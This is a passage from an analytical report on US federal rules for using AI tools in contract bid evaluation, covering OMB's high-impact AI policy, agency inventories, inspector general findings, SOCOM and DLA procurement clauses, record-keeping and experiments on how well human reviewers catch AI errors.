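### The same weakness handled in two ways

Suppose the cybersecurity solicitation requires round-the-clock monitoring of six sites and a response to any serious alert within 30 minutes. An AI tool drafts this weakness for the $21 million offeror: "The proposal does not describe overnight staffing, which creates a risk of slow response." The claim is wrong, because a table on page 143 of the proposal lists two analysts on the night shift.

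One evaluator changes "does not describe" to "does not adequately describe" and accepts the finding. The source selection authority copies the sentence into the decision and concludes that the proposal is not worth an extra $2.5 million. The edit makes matters slightly worse because it makes a false statement about the proposal look like an opinion.

Another evaluator opens the proposal, finds the table and rejects the tool's claim. She still sees a problem, because two analysts could handle one serious alert but would probably miss the 30-minute limit if a second came in at the same time. She records that narrower weakness, with the page number. The source selection authority asks her whether the cheaper offeror has the same problem and learns that it has four analysts at night. He decides that the more expensive proposal's better reporting software does not justify paying more for a smaller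 night shift, and records that reason.

The $18.5 million offeror wins either way, but the files are very different:

| Part of the record | Draft adopted | Draft checked |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness | Overnight staffing not adequately described | Two night analysts (page 143) might miss the limit if two alerts coincide |
| Evidence of the evaluator's work | One added word | The rejected claim, the page that disproved it and the reason for the new finding |
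| The official's reasons | The same sentence, then the conclusion | A comparison of the night shifts, and why better software is not worth $2.5 million |
| The loser's likely protest | Page 143 contradicts the finding, and the file offers no other reason | Two analysts are enough, which is a disagreement about judgment |

An evaluator can exercise independent judgment without editing an AI tool's draft. She might check the tool's sentence about staffing against the proposal, find it correct, and keep it word for word. A short note of what she looked at and why she agreed would then be better evidence of judgment than any number of wording changes.

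The same tool could write that note and supply the page references, the reason for rejecting its first draft and the official's comparison of the night shifts. A good record therefore no longer proves that anyone exercised judgment, although a poor one can still expose a lack of it. Independent judgment depends on whether evaluators still open the proposal after the tool has produced many correct drafts in a row. Researchers have tested this in experiments on automation bias.

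## When federal AI policy requires human oversight

The FAR expressly requires independent judgment only in the final choice of a winner. For the summaries, findings and ratings that come earlier, any federal duty to keep people involved comes mainly from OMB's general policy on government AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). This memo, known as M-25-21, requires human oversight and six other safeguards, but only for AI that counts as "high-impact". Agencies seem to have almost never put bid evaluation in that category. David Timm, a Burr & Forman partner who litigates bid protests for contractors, argues that it plainly belongs there.

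### The definition of high-impact AI

AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of six interests:

- a person's or entity's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- a person's or entity's access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- a person's or entity's access to critical government resources or services
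- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

The memo does not cover software that only follows rules people wrote, so it excludes a program that counts pages or checks for an attachment, as well as the automatic pump seal order described earlier. It does cover a language model that checks for the same attachment, however simple the task.

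OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients and screening applicants for federal jobs. If an official decides that a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition, the official must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. Bid evaluation is not on the list. The closest entry covers requests for "critical federal services, processes, and benefits", with loans and public housing as examples.

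The list is not exhaustive, so bid evaluation could still qualify under the definition. But the agency would have to reach that conclusion without a presumption, and an official who decides that bid evaluation does not qualify need not give the Chief AI Officer the same written notice.

### The seven minimum practices

Agencies must apply seven practices to high-impact AI. The right-hand column shows what each might involve for a tool that drafts strengths and weaknesses.

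| Practice | Applied to a tool that drafts findings |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run the tool on past proposals and compare its findings with the evaluation board's |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data quality, likely effects and costs, have someone outside the project review them, and have an official sign for the risk |
| Ongoing monitoring | Check whether a model update or a new kind of solicitation has changed the results |
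| Training | Teach evaluators about this tool's errors, not just AI in general |
| Human oversight, intervention and accountability | Decide who checks which findings, and who can stop the tool |
| Remedies or appeals | Offer a timely human review to those the decision harms |
| Feedback | Give evaluators and offerors a way to report problems |

OMB asks for oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" but does not specify who must review what, or when. It does not require a person to approve each output, and gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act immediately and cannot practicably wait for approval. An agency could therefore argue that monitoring a tool, or reviewing a sample of its work afterwards, is enough.

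The impact assessment may protect offerors more than the remedy practice does. The assessment requires a reviewer who did not help develop the tool and a signature from someone who accepts the risk. The remedy practice refers to "individuals" affected by AI-enabled decisions, and most offerors are companies.

### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

The Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular tool. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of the tool in its setting, that following the practice would do more harm than good to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

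Pilots are exempt from the practices without a waiver if they are limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer certifies them, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. OMB does not say how large or long a pilot may be. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) identifies this exemption as new since the previous administration's memo.

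Opting out would be awkward in a competition because the agency would assess one offeror's proposal with AI and a rival's without it. An agency could avoid this problem by piloting the tool on competitions it has already decided.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses followed the practices. If a use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. Some agencies instead reclassified uses as not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland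 Security, had not posted an update.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy for a tool that the department had classed as not high-impact and that did not need a waiver.

Enforcement rests mostly with OMB and the agencies. OMB notes that the memo creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a losing offeror would probably need another legal ground to challenge an award.

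### When AI output is a principal basis

M-25-21 does not define "principal basis". The word "a" in front of it suggests that a decision can have several, so AI output could qualify alongside the evaluators' own notes. A footnote in the companion memorandum on buying AI, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), adopts M-25-21's definition but paraphrases this part as "the primary basis", which would allow only one. M-25-21's wording is the better guide because the definition itself is in that memo.

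An agency cannot take a tool out of the high-impact category just by having an official approve its outputs. OMB states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". But it accepts, in a footnote, that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact area without being a principal basis for the decision. The agency has to work out how much the decision rests on the AI output, and the memo gives no method for doing so.

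The closest thing to an official method appears in a memo about hiring, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued it on 27 August after consulting OMB. The memo quotes OMB's definition unchanged, more than a year after M-25-21, and defers to M-25-21 if the two conflict.

OPM calls the test for whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision "functional, not formal". Agencies should identify where the justification for the decision actually comes from. If an official reviews the underlying documents, evaluates them against the criteria and justifies the result from them, the AI output is generally not a principal basis. If the official merely restates the tool's reasons in the record without checking them against the application, the output is a principal basis even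 though a person signed the decision.

Both evaluators received the tool's false finding about overnight staffing. Under this test, the one who changed a word relied on the tool's justification, while the one who opened the proposal at page 143 supplied her own.

OPM's hiring examples suggest how the test might apply to other bid evaluation tasks:

| AI task | Probably not a principal basis | Probably a principal basis |
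|---|---|---|
| Flagging a missing certification | An official checks the file before excluding the offeror | The flag alone excludes the offeror |
| Summarising a proposal | Evaluators read the proposal and cite it in their findings | Evaluators write their findings from the summary |
| Drafting a weakness | The evaluator confirms it in the proposal and can justify it from there | The evaluator's reasons restate the tool's |
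| Scoring a proposal | An official can trace the score to the criteria and the proposal | Nobody can trace how the tool reached the score |

The analogy is limited because OMB's six interests include employment but not winning a contract. OPM also says its assessments are its own views, not official OMB determinations.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to how much they leave out. He told FedScoop that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). By contrast, OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, thinks agencies are too ready to treat any AI in hiring as high-impact.

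Anex-Ries has the stronger argument, at least for bids, because an agency needs to classify a tool before deploying it, but under OPM's test the correct classification depends on what evaluators do afterwards. If the agency assumes that evaluators will check the tool's work, the tool is not high-impact, and M-25-21 does not require the agency to monitor whether they do. OPM makes sampling and quality assurance a condition for some hiring uses, but no equivalent guidance exists for bid evaluation.

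### Testing the claim that bid evaluation qualifies

In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm writes that there is "no doubt" that evaluating bids with generative AI fits the definition. His examples are tools that help disqualify a bid, rank proposals or assign strengths and weaknesses. He argues that because these uses directly affect who wins, they serve as the principal basis for decisions with significant effects on contractors and government spending.

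He is right about the size of the effect. The definition requires a legal, material, binding or significant effect, and the award of a $20 million contract easily has at least one of these.

Timm's argument about the principal basis goes too far. AI output can affect a decision without being a principal basis for it, and OMB's footnote leaves that possibility open. Timm includes tools that evaluators rely on only "in part", but partial reliance might mean only using a summary to find the right page. His argument about disqualification is stronger, because a single wrong output can end an offeror's chances if nobody checks it.

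The argument is weakest on the list of interests, which does not include "contractors and government spending". Timm relies on a shorter statement in the memo about effects on "rights or safety", but OMB refers readers from that statement to the full definition. An offeror could argue that a contract gives it access to "critical government resources", but that reading is strained because the company is selling to the government, not applying for help from it. A tool that judged whether a firm was eligible for a small-business contracting programme would fit the definition better, because the list includes access to "other programs".

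The better argument depends on what the agency is buying. The list includes health, safety and critical infrastructure, no matter whose they are. Suppose the cybersecurity contract is for protecting the control systems of several dams. If an AI rating leads the agency to choose a company that cannot respond to an attack, the decision could have a significant effect on public safety. The same tool might then be high-impact for that contract but not for an office furniture contract. The evaluation exists largely to predict the contractor's performance, so it would not be very convincing for an agency to answer that the danger comes from that later performance rather than from the award.

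Some AI bid evaluation is probably high-impact, but the definition does not cover all of it, and there is plenty of room for doubt. Agencies can apply the practices for high-impact AI even when the definition does not require them. OPM reminds agencies that labeling a tool high-impact does not prohibit its use.

Agencies have a reason to avoid calling an evaluation tool high-impact, however, because doing so concedes that its output is a principal basis for a decision. If that decision is the award, a losing offeror could quote the label as evidence that the source selection authority did not exercise independent judgment. The label does not strictly rule out independent judgment, because an official may rely heavily on a report and still add their own comparison. But a cautious agency lawyer would probably prefer to label the tool not high-impact, and the agency would then have no duty to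 test it.

### Defence agencies and the memo on buying AI

Timm reports that only a handful of solicitations, all from the Department of Defense, have warned offerors that evaluators might use generative AI. He finds this ironic because he believes OMB's memos exempt the department.

M-25-21 mostly does not exempt the Department of Defense. It applies to executive and military departments unless it provides otherwise. The phrase Timm quotes, "except for the Department of Defense", appears in the section that requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses, and again in a footnote about listing uses in an agency's AI strategy. Only the intelligence agencies are exempt from the seven practices, so defence contracting offices must apply them to high-impact AI and report waivers, just as civilian offices do.

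Two exceptions narrow this somewhat. Some intelligence agencies are part of the Department of Defense, and M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. That exclusion would not usually apply to an ordinary contracting tool, but it might apply to one that handles classified proposals. Because of the inventory exemption, outsiders also have no list of individual defence uses to check.

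Timm also argues that the memos require civilian agencies to disclose high-impact AI in their solicitations. That duty comes from M-25-22, which covers AI systems and services "acquired by or on behalf of" agencies. When an agency is buying AI from a company, it must, when practicable, disclose in the solicitation whether its planned use of the AI is high-impact and tell vendors what documentation they will have to provide. The passage Timm cites on testing "proposed solutions" also concerns AI that a vendor offers, not AI used to read the vendor's proposal.

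M-25-22 applies to evaluation software that an agency buys. If the agency expects a high-impact use, the solicitation should disclose that, and the contract must let the agency test the product regularly and comply with M-25-21. These rules apply to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025. They do not apply to tools the agency built itself or to common commercial products, such as a word processor with some AI features.

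Under either reading of "high-impact", M-25-22 does not require the agency to tell companies competing for the cybersecurity contract that AI will help assess their proposals, because the agency is buying cybersecurity from them rather than AI. Timm makes a good case that agencies should disclose this, but OMB has not yet required it.

### How agencies have labelled procurement tools

Civilian agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the latest total at 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier.

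Timm reviewed the inventories and counted more than 50 uses of generative or similar AI in procurement or administrative work. Only one was labeled high-impact, a VA tool for claims adjudication and financial decision-making, so the inventories may list no high-impact tools for choosing contractors. The uses without the label include a Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tool that helps draft technical evaluations. Timm also says VA reported no independent review, monitoring process or operator training for its procurement tools.

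The count is rough because it mixes procurement with general administration. Timm's examples include VA GPT, a general-purpose chat tool. He also lists a General Services Administration tool as not high-impact, but FedScoop found that the agency's inventory did not sort uses by risk at all, so the lack of a label does not mean the agency decided the tool was low-risk.

Like procurement tools, many other federal AI uses lack the high-impact label. HHS gave it to just two of nearly 450 uses, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, and had downgraded several others. VA had 90 high-impact uses in operation in April 2026, many of them presumably medical. Agencies do different work, but a gap this large suggests that they also read the definition differently. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that agencies often treat a tool as not high-impact if it does not make the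 decision directly. That test exempts more tools than OPM's, which also depends on whether the official's reasons are independent of the tool's.

### What the inspectors general found

Timm cites two 2026 reports by inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments. Neither covers procurement, but both describe problems that could easily occur in it.

VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how medical staff used VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA had labelled neither tool high-impact, though it had given that label to Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts notes from patient visits, and applied safeguards to it. Staff were using the chat tools for much the same job. Of 135 prompts they had shared in an internal application, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

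VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors said the comparison was flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes something new. They recommended that VA consider adapting the Scribe safeguards for the chat tools, and VA agreed.

An agency could make the same mistake in procurement by carefully testing a purpose-built evaluation tool while its evaluators draft the same findings in an untested chat tool. The inventory might not show this, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report uses of off-the-shelf AI in consolidated form, so a chat tool's use in evaluating bids need not have its own entry.

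The VA inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence. They classed this use as not high-impact because they did not use AI as the principal basis for decisions, and they checked its output against the source material. Their complaint was evidently that VA had paid too little attention to how its staff used a chat tool, not that every use of one needs the safeguards.

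USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) reports a more basic failure at the Department of Agriculture. Inspectors selected eight AI uses that might be high-impact, judging by their descriptions, and asked for records of how the department had classified them. The department's information office had not performed or documented the required reviews. The department had also missed the April deadline for the seven practices, and 73 of its 82 operating AI uses had started without the required security authorisation.

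The eight uses were not a random sample, so they do not show how often the department skipped a review. But they do mean that a tool may lack a high-impact label because no one judged whether it needed one. The department has agreed to require an impact assessment form for every AI use, with a target date of 30 September 2026.

### AI use that the agency does not know about

USDA OIG defines "shadow AI" as staff's use of AI tools without the IT department's approval or oversight. For example, an evaluator might paste a proposal into a personal chatbot account to get a list of weaknesses. The agency cannot test or monitor a tool it does not know about, and the offeror's confidential prices and methods may end up on a private company's servers.

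The Department of Agriculture was poorly placed to find unauthorized chatbot use. It compiled its inventory by asking the owners of AI projects to report them once a year, and someone using a chatbot without permission is unlikely to report it. The inspectors could not verify that the list was complete.

Such use may also leave little trace. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, though relying on the output in a decision may. An offeror who suspects that a chatbot wrote the weaknesses assigned to its proposal could therefore have trouble proving it.

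Timm blames lax oversight for encouraging shadow AI, but overly slow oversight could encourage it too. If a long wait for an impact assessment delays a tool's approval, an evaluator with 6,000 pages to read has an obvious reason to use an unapproved one. An agency can reduce this risk by quickly approving a tool for simpler tasks and telling staff exactly where its use must stop.

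## Limits that agencies have placed on AI tools

Limits on an AI tool can cover the tasks it performs, its power to act on the results, the data it handles, the records the agency keeps, or who may overrule it. Most published federal limits restrict the tasks and leave the final decision to people. They include much less about records and overrides, although an outsider would need both to check whether staff followed the other limits.

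The U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM) has published one of the few clauses on using AI to evaluate bids. The most concrete controls, however, apply to a Defense Logistics Agency purchasing system that may not use AI.

### The Special Operations Command notice

SOCOM released solicitation H9240026RE001 on 30 March 2026, inviting small businesses to compete to provide special operations forces with training, programme support, intelligence and other services. GovCon Wire's *USSOCOM Issues $2.7B RFP for SOF Global Services Delivery Contract* put the potential value at $2.65 billion. The notice, reproduced in SamSearch's *SOF Global Services Delivery (SOFGSD)* (2026), names the Symphony Procurement Suite as the software SOCOM intends to use for submitting and evaluating proposals. It does not identify the AI tool, which may or may not be part of Symphony.

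The terms on AI are in clause L1.8, which the Commerce Department's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR) Appendix* (2026) reprints.

| What the clause provides | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The government "may employ AI as a tool to assist" in reviewing proposals | Undisclosed use, but little else | Whether evaluators use it at all, and on every proposal or only some |
| Tasks "such as" summarising, identifying compliance, and highlighting potential strengths, weaknesses or risks | Nothing specific, because the tasks are examples | Other supporting tasks, such as drafting a rating |
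| Government personnel alone make "all final evaluation judgements and source selection decisions" | A tool or a contractor settling a rating or picking the winner | How much of a draft an evaluator may adopt, and whether anyone must open the proposal |
| The government will not delegate decision-making authority to an AI tool | An automatic exclusion or award | Any influence short of a formal decision |
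| Use of the tool follows the rules protecting proprietary and source selection information | Pasting a proposal into a personal chatbot account | How the agency checks that staff comply |
| The tool is "output-only" | Unclear, because the clause does not define the term | Whether the tool can write to the evaluation file |
| "Any generated report data is not saved" | Probably a lasting copy of offerors' confidential information | How anyone could later compare the tool's draft with the evaluator's finding |
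| Proposal data does not go to outside systems "without appropriate safeguards and authorizations" | Unauthorised transfers | Authorised ones, and who decides what is appropriate |

The clause requires the evaluator to make only the "final" judgment, so it allows an evaluator to adopt the tool's list of weaknesses without reading the proposal. The FAR still requires independent judgment in choosing a winner, but SOCOM adds no duty to check the earlier findings.

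Burr & Forman objects most to the highlighting of strengths and weaknesses, because in a tradeoff these are "essentially the entire basis for award". That is true of tradeoffs, but SOCOM apparently planned to award these contracts without one. Sweetspot's *SOFGSD DRAFT CANCELLED* summarizes the draft documents, which describe a two-step process. Evaluators eliminate noncompliant proposals, then rank the rest by scores that offerors give themselves and evaluators verify. The 10 to 15 highest-rated offerors with acceptable prices win contracts.

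If the final version kept that design, identifying compliance is the riskiest task on SOCOM's list, though it sounds the most clerical. Wrongly flagging a proposal as noncompliant could eliminate a company at the first step unless an evaluator checked the flag. Burr & Forman's objection may apply better to later orders. The clause refers to requests for "task order" proposals, so SOCOM seems to want the same freedom when the winning companies compete for individual jobs.

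### What "not saved" removes

The sentence about not saving data appears in a paragraph on confidentiality, so SOCOM probably wrote it to reassure offerors, who have good reason not to want their prices and methods stored in a tool. But the sentence covers the tool's reports as well as any proposal text they repeat, and those reports are the best evidence of what the tool contributed.

If the tool drafts the false weakness about overnight staffing and an evaluator pastes it into the evaluation record, nothing shows where it came from. An offeror could argue that evaluators broke the solicitation's promise by letting the tool make the judgment, but would have no draft to compare with the finding. Burr & Forman gives an example from a protest that GAO decided in January 2026. Salient CRGT alleged that an agency had relied on AI instead of its evaluators, then abandoned the argument, apparently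 because it lacked the information to support it.

The same gap is now part of a lawsuit over an Army contract worth roughly $450 million. Trax International alleges that the Army's records do not show whether an evaluator or an AI tool identified the winner's strengths, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). The law firm Tully Rinckey reports that the Army denied that the source selection authority used AI to evaluate proposals, while Trax complains that the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board did. Saved AI outputs would let the Army answer that question from its own files.

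SOCOM's promise may also be hard to honor lawfully, because an output that evaluators rely on may be a federal record that the agency must retain. The promise could be consistent with that duty if it covers only the tool's own storage and evaluators save elsewhere any outputs they rely on, but the clause does not require them to save anything.

### Solicitation terms that restrict offerors instead

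Terms like SOCOM's are rare. The Commerce Department appendix collects sample language on AI from several agencies, and SOCOM's clause is the only entry under "Government Use". The other samples govern how companies may use AI to write their proposals.

Some of those samples also let the government use its own software to review proposals, with weaker protection than SOCOM offers. One, which names no agency, lets the government compare proposals against AI-generated text, consider the results of AI detectors, and remove a proposal that is "subjectively similar". It does not require a named official to confirm the result. An offeror who wrote every word could have trouble disproving a detector's score. A Commerce solicitation called NETS also permits detection tools but leaves disqualification to the contracting officer's discretion, so at least one identifiable person is responsible.

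Another sample lets the government hold a virtual interview of up to 30 minutes before it finalises the rating if the software flags a proposal as suspicious. This is a much better use of a doubtful output, because the interview gives the evaluators new evidence to rate of whether the company understands its own proposal.

Agencies have a practical reason to want automatic screening. The Commerce Department's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which some agencies found a 40% increase in proposals, driven by AI tools, with nearly 90% of them non-compliant. It does not explain how the survey measured either figure, so the figures are better evidence of buyers' complaints than of the size of the problem. The document recommends telling offerors whether the government may use AI detectors, and it says agency-approved detectors are preferable. The LAB, the unit that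 wrote it, describes it as an idea or opinion, not formal policy.

### Bots that look things up and AI that reads proposals

Before awarding a contract, a contracting officer must decide whether the company is "responsible", which includes checking its record and whether the government has barred it from contracts. GSA built a bot called CODY to help. Officials told FedScoop that it gathers the required data into a checklist and looks for federal debts and exclusions. The consultancy Winvale describes it as robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed series of steps) and lists government databases such as SAM.gov among its sources.

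The Army's DORA (Determination of Responsibility Assistant) does a similar job and appears to work similarly. The Federal Acquisition Institute's *Contractor Responsibility* describes bots for this purpose as robotic process automation that carries out steps to "assist Contracting Officers" with the determination. By that description, neither bot would count as AI under OMB's policy. They can still be wrong, for instance if a database is out of date or two companies have similar names, but an officer can find the error by opening the same database.

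A bot that follows simple rules can still have considerable power to act. The Federal Acquisition Institute's *GSA Market Research & Contractor Suitability Automation* describes a planned bot that would retrieve an offeror's data to help with the award decision. After someone had selected a winner, the bot would also draft and file various memos. An agency should authorise data retrieval and memo filing separately, because only the second changes the file.

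Contract Acquisition Lifecycle Intelligence (CALI), another GSA tool, uses machine learning to evaluate proposals against the solicitation's requirements, according to GSA's *AI inventory*. The contracting officer starts the process by sending the solicitation and all the proposals to a source selection module, which passes them to CALI. GSA's *AI use case inventory* (2025) still listed the tool in January 2025, but the listing does not prove that anyone was using it for live awards.

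The officer must start CALI. This requirement limits when the tool runs and which documents it receives. It also means that every offeror's proposal goes in together, which should make unequal treatment less likely. But the officer acts before CALI produces any output, so the requirement does not ensure that someone checks the result.

### The Incirlik trial

At Incirlik Air Base in Türkiye, the Air Force's 39th Contracting Squadron has been testing a process in which people write the documents and AI reviews them, rather than the reverse. *Augmented Acquisition* (Haroun, 2026) describes the trial. Haroun is chief executive of Eudia, which makes the software, so the paper is partly a case for the company's own product.

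When a contracting officer drafts a document, such as a justification for buying from a single company, the tool compares it with the FAR, defence and Air Force rules, local policy and earlier contract files. It flags missing clauses, wrong citations and incomplete explanations, and gives the relevant rule and a plain-language reason for each. The officer can accept, modify or reject every finding. The paper says the tool can also review pricing memoranda and source selection documents.

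Officers can judge more independently when they write the document before seeing the tool's output. They have already worked out and recorded their reasons, so they would have to change their minds to accept a wrong finding. When AI writes the first draft, the evaluator may not yet have a position. Even when the officer writes first, they may assume that a document with no flags is correct.

One of the paper's examples shows why the power to reject a tool's flag matters. The tool flags a contract for omitting FAR clause 52.204-25, which bans certain telecommunications equipment. Following the FAR overhaul, however, the Defense Logistics Agency's May 2026 purchasing terms replace references to that clause with references to 52.240-91 (DLA 2026). A tool working from the old text could cite the old clause to flag a contract that correctly uses the new one.

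After about five months of operation, Haroun estimates that the software could cut the time to award by 31% for simplified purchases and 43% for complex source selections. These figures are projections, not measured differences between contracts with and without the tool. The results section reports fewer errors in several kinds of document but gives no error rates. The officers' right to reject a finding is a sound design, but the reported results do not yet show how often they use it.

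### How the Defense Logistics Agency automates awards

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) lets software complete some awards. Its *Master Solicitation for Simplified Acquisition*, which DLA lists as current in its May 2026 revision, covers automated purchases up to the simplified acquisition threshold, normally $350,000. Some awards are "buyer assisted" and others are fully automated.

Suppliers enter quotations on DLA's website, usually by 3 p.m. Eastern time on the closing date. The software evaluates only "qualified quotations", which take no exception to the solicitation's terms, and compares them on price alone. It adds a fixed amount to some prices, such as $200 for unused government surplus. It can extend the deadline by three business days and email the suppliers still in contention to invite revised quotations. It breaks ties in favor of a domestic product, then a small business,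 then the shortest delivery, then the earliest quotation. It then posts the award online and emails the winning supplier a link to the order.

Purchases estimated at or below the micro-purchase threshold, normally $15,000, can move faster. The software starts evaluating three business days after the solicitation is issued and repeats the evaluation daily, so an award can come before the closing date.

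Several conditions interrupt this process, but not all of them bring in a person:

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| The item needs first article testing or production lot testing | Staff evaluate the quotations and make the award |
| The software cannot make a fully automated award | Staff take over |
| A supplier offers an alternate product, changes the packaging or quantity, or adds remarks | That quotation cannot win automatically, but the software can still choose another supplier |
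| A quotation arrives after evaluation has begun | The software ignores it. A contracting officer may consider it only if staff are already reviewing the purchase |
| A firm registered within the past 60 days submits far more quotations than new firms usually do | DLA excludes those quotations from both automated and manual awards |

A supplier who types a helpful remark next to a low price could therefore lose to a more expensive rival without anyone at DLA reading the remark. DLA accepts that risk to save time and warns suppliers about it in advance.

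The criteria also change when a purchase goes to a contracting officer for manual evaluation. The officer considers price, delivery, past performance, and any available risk assessments of the item, price and supplier. Of these factors, the software uses only price, with delivery time as a tie-breaker. A supplier can quote a longer delivery time than DLA requested and still qualify for an automated award.

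DLA's software clearly completes awards itself, but it is a poor precedent for letting AI do so. DLA describes it as using "price reasonableness logic and other automated filters", which sounds like fixed rules, and its lawfulness probably depends on the rules being fixed. A language model comparing two cybersecurity proposals would have far more discretion, even if it could not issue any orders.

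### Who can override DLA's system

DLA's internal rules in *Part 13* are more specific about overrides than SOCOM's clause. They exclude services, items without a national stock number, and orders under certain existing contracts from automated solicitation. The system's specifications include the criteria for excluding other items from automated evaluation or award. Only an official called the Procurement Process Owner can approve changes to the system's exclusion capabilities.

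The head of a contracting activity, a senior official in charge of a buying organisation, can also exclude an individual purchase or material from the automated process. Each buying organisation must record a reason for every exclusion and report its exclusions monthly to DLA's acquisition programmes office. An auditor could therefore find out why a type of valve, for example, was excluded.

These rules control whether the software handles a purchase, but not whether someone checks a particular result. They require a reason only for taking purchases away from the software. That makes sense for cheap, standard parts. In bid evaluation, the same requirement would encourage a busy evaluator to accept a doubtful finding, because rejecting it would mean more paperwork.

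### Making a limit enforceable

SOCOM's promise that people will make the final judgments depends almost entirely on staff behaving as intended. An agency could make such a promise enforceable with system permissions, saved outputs, a named reviewer, and a log of overrides and the reasons for them.

Permissions come first because they limit the tool even when nobody is monitoring it. An agency can let the tool read proposals and write drafts in a separate workspace, but block it from entering findings in the evaluation record, changing a rating or excluding an offeror. The agency can also restrict what the tool retrieves. The Navy's NAVWAR calls for role-based access in its requirements for an AI system, so that the AI answers only from data the user may see. The system is not specifically for bid evaluation, but in a source selection, the same restriction could keep the AI from showing an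 offeror's prices to a technical evaluator.

Limiting an AI tool's permissions cannot stop an evaluator from copying its draft word for word, so the agency also needs to keep the draft. NAVWAR requires tamper-evident logs of prompts, outputs and source documents, which is almost the opposite of SOCOM's approach. *Keeping Humans in Command* (Roe and Turnipseed, 2026) proposes similar logs for acquisition, with versioned outputs, citations to the underlying documents, and a record of whether the reviewer accepted, modified or rejected each output. The framework is not government policy. Confidentiality is not a good reason to keep fewer records, because the agency can require the vendor to delete its copy and store its own with the proposals, which are at least as sensitive.

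"Duly appointed Government personnel" covers a group of people, and any of them could assume that someone else did the checking. Roe and Turnipseed propose adding an annex to each source selection plan that lists the AI uses, the level of oversight for each, the accountable officials, and the events that require escalation. The system should also record who reviewed each output. If one evaluator approved 200 findings in the hour before a deadline, the source selection authority would want to know that before relying on them.

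Roe and Turnipseed suggest logging a reason code for each override, along with the context and evidence the reviewer saw. A code such as "inaccurate" is quick to enter and easy to count, but it would not help much in a protest. For the false staffing weakness, a useful entry would be "Rejected. Page 143 lists two analysts on the night shift." Evaluators should also have to give a page reference when they accept a finding, so that accepting is not easier than rejecting. At one minute each, 600 findings would add ten hours of work, shared among the board's members, which is a noticeable but small amount of work for a $20 million contract.

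Someone outside the evaluation also has to read the log and be able to act on it. If evaluators keep rejecting the staffing weaknesses the tool identifies for the same reason, that person should be able to stop the tool from doing that task until the vendor or the agency fixes the problem. If evaluators almost never reject anything, the tool may be very accurate, or they may have stopped checking. The agency can't tell which from the log alone, so it would have to test its evaluators with findings it already knows are wrong.

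## Whether individual reviewers catch AI errors

Researchers have run experiments to measure how often law students, doctors, recruiters and bankers catch AI errors. Reviewers caught most of the errors in some experiments and missed most of them in others. None of the experiments described here took place in a live federal source selection, so none gives a detection rate for proposal evaluators.

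### Three measures of a reviewer

The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes for the worse. Combined accuracy is the share of outputs that are right after review.

Suppose a tool drafts 600 findings and 60 of them are wrong. An evaluator catches 30 of the wrong ones (50%) but also overrides 27 of the 540 correct ones (5%). That leaves 57 wrong findings, 30 that the evaluator missed and 27 that the evaluator introduced. The review raises accuracy from 90% to 90.5% and takes ten hours even at one minute per finding.

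If *e* is the tool's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *w* the wrongful override rate, review improves accuracy only when *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*. This condition becomes harder to meet as tools improve. If only 12 of the 600 findings were wrong, the same evaluator would correct 6 of them and wrongly change about 29 correct ones. The formula weights every mistake equally, but an agency should care much more about an error that eliminates an offeror than about a needlessly softened weakness.

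People often reject correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, making decisions with AI advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials. The cadets did so less often, but they were no more likely than the public to follow correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

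### Law students checking court files

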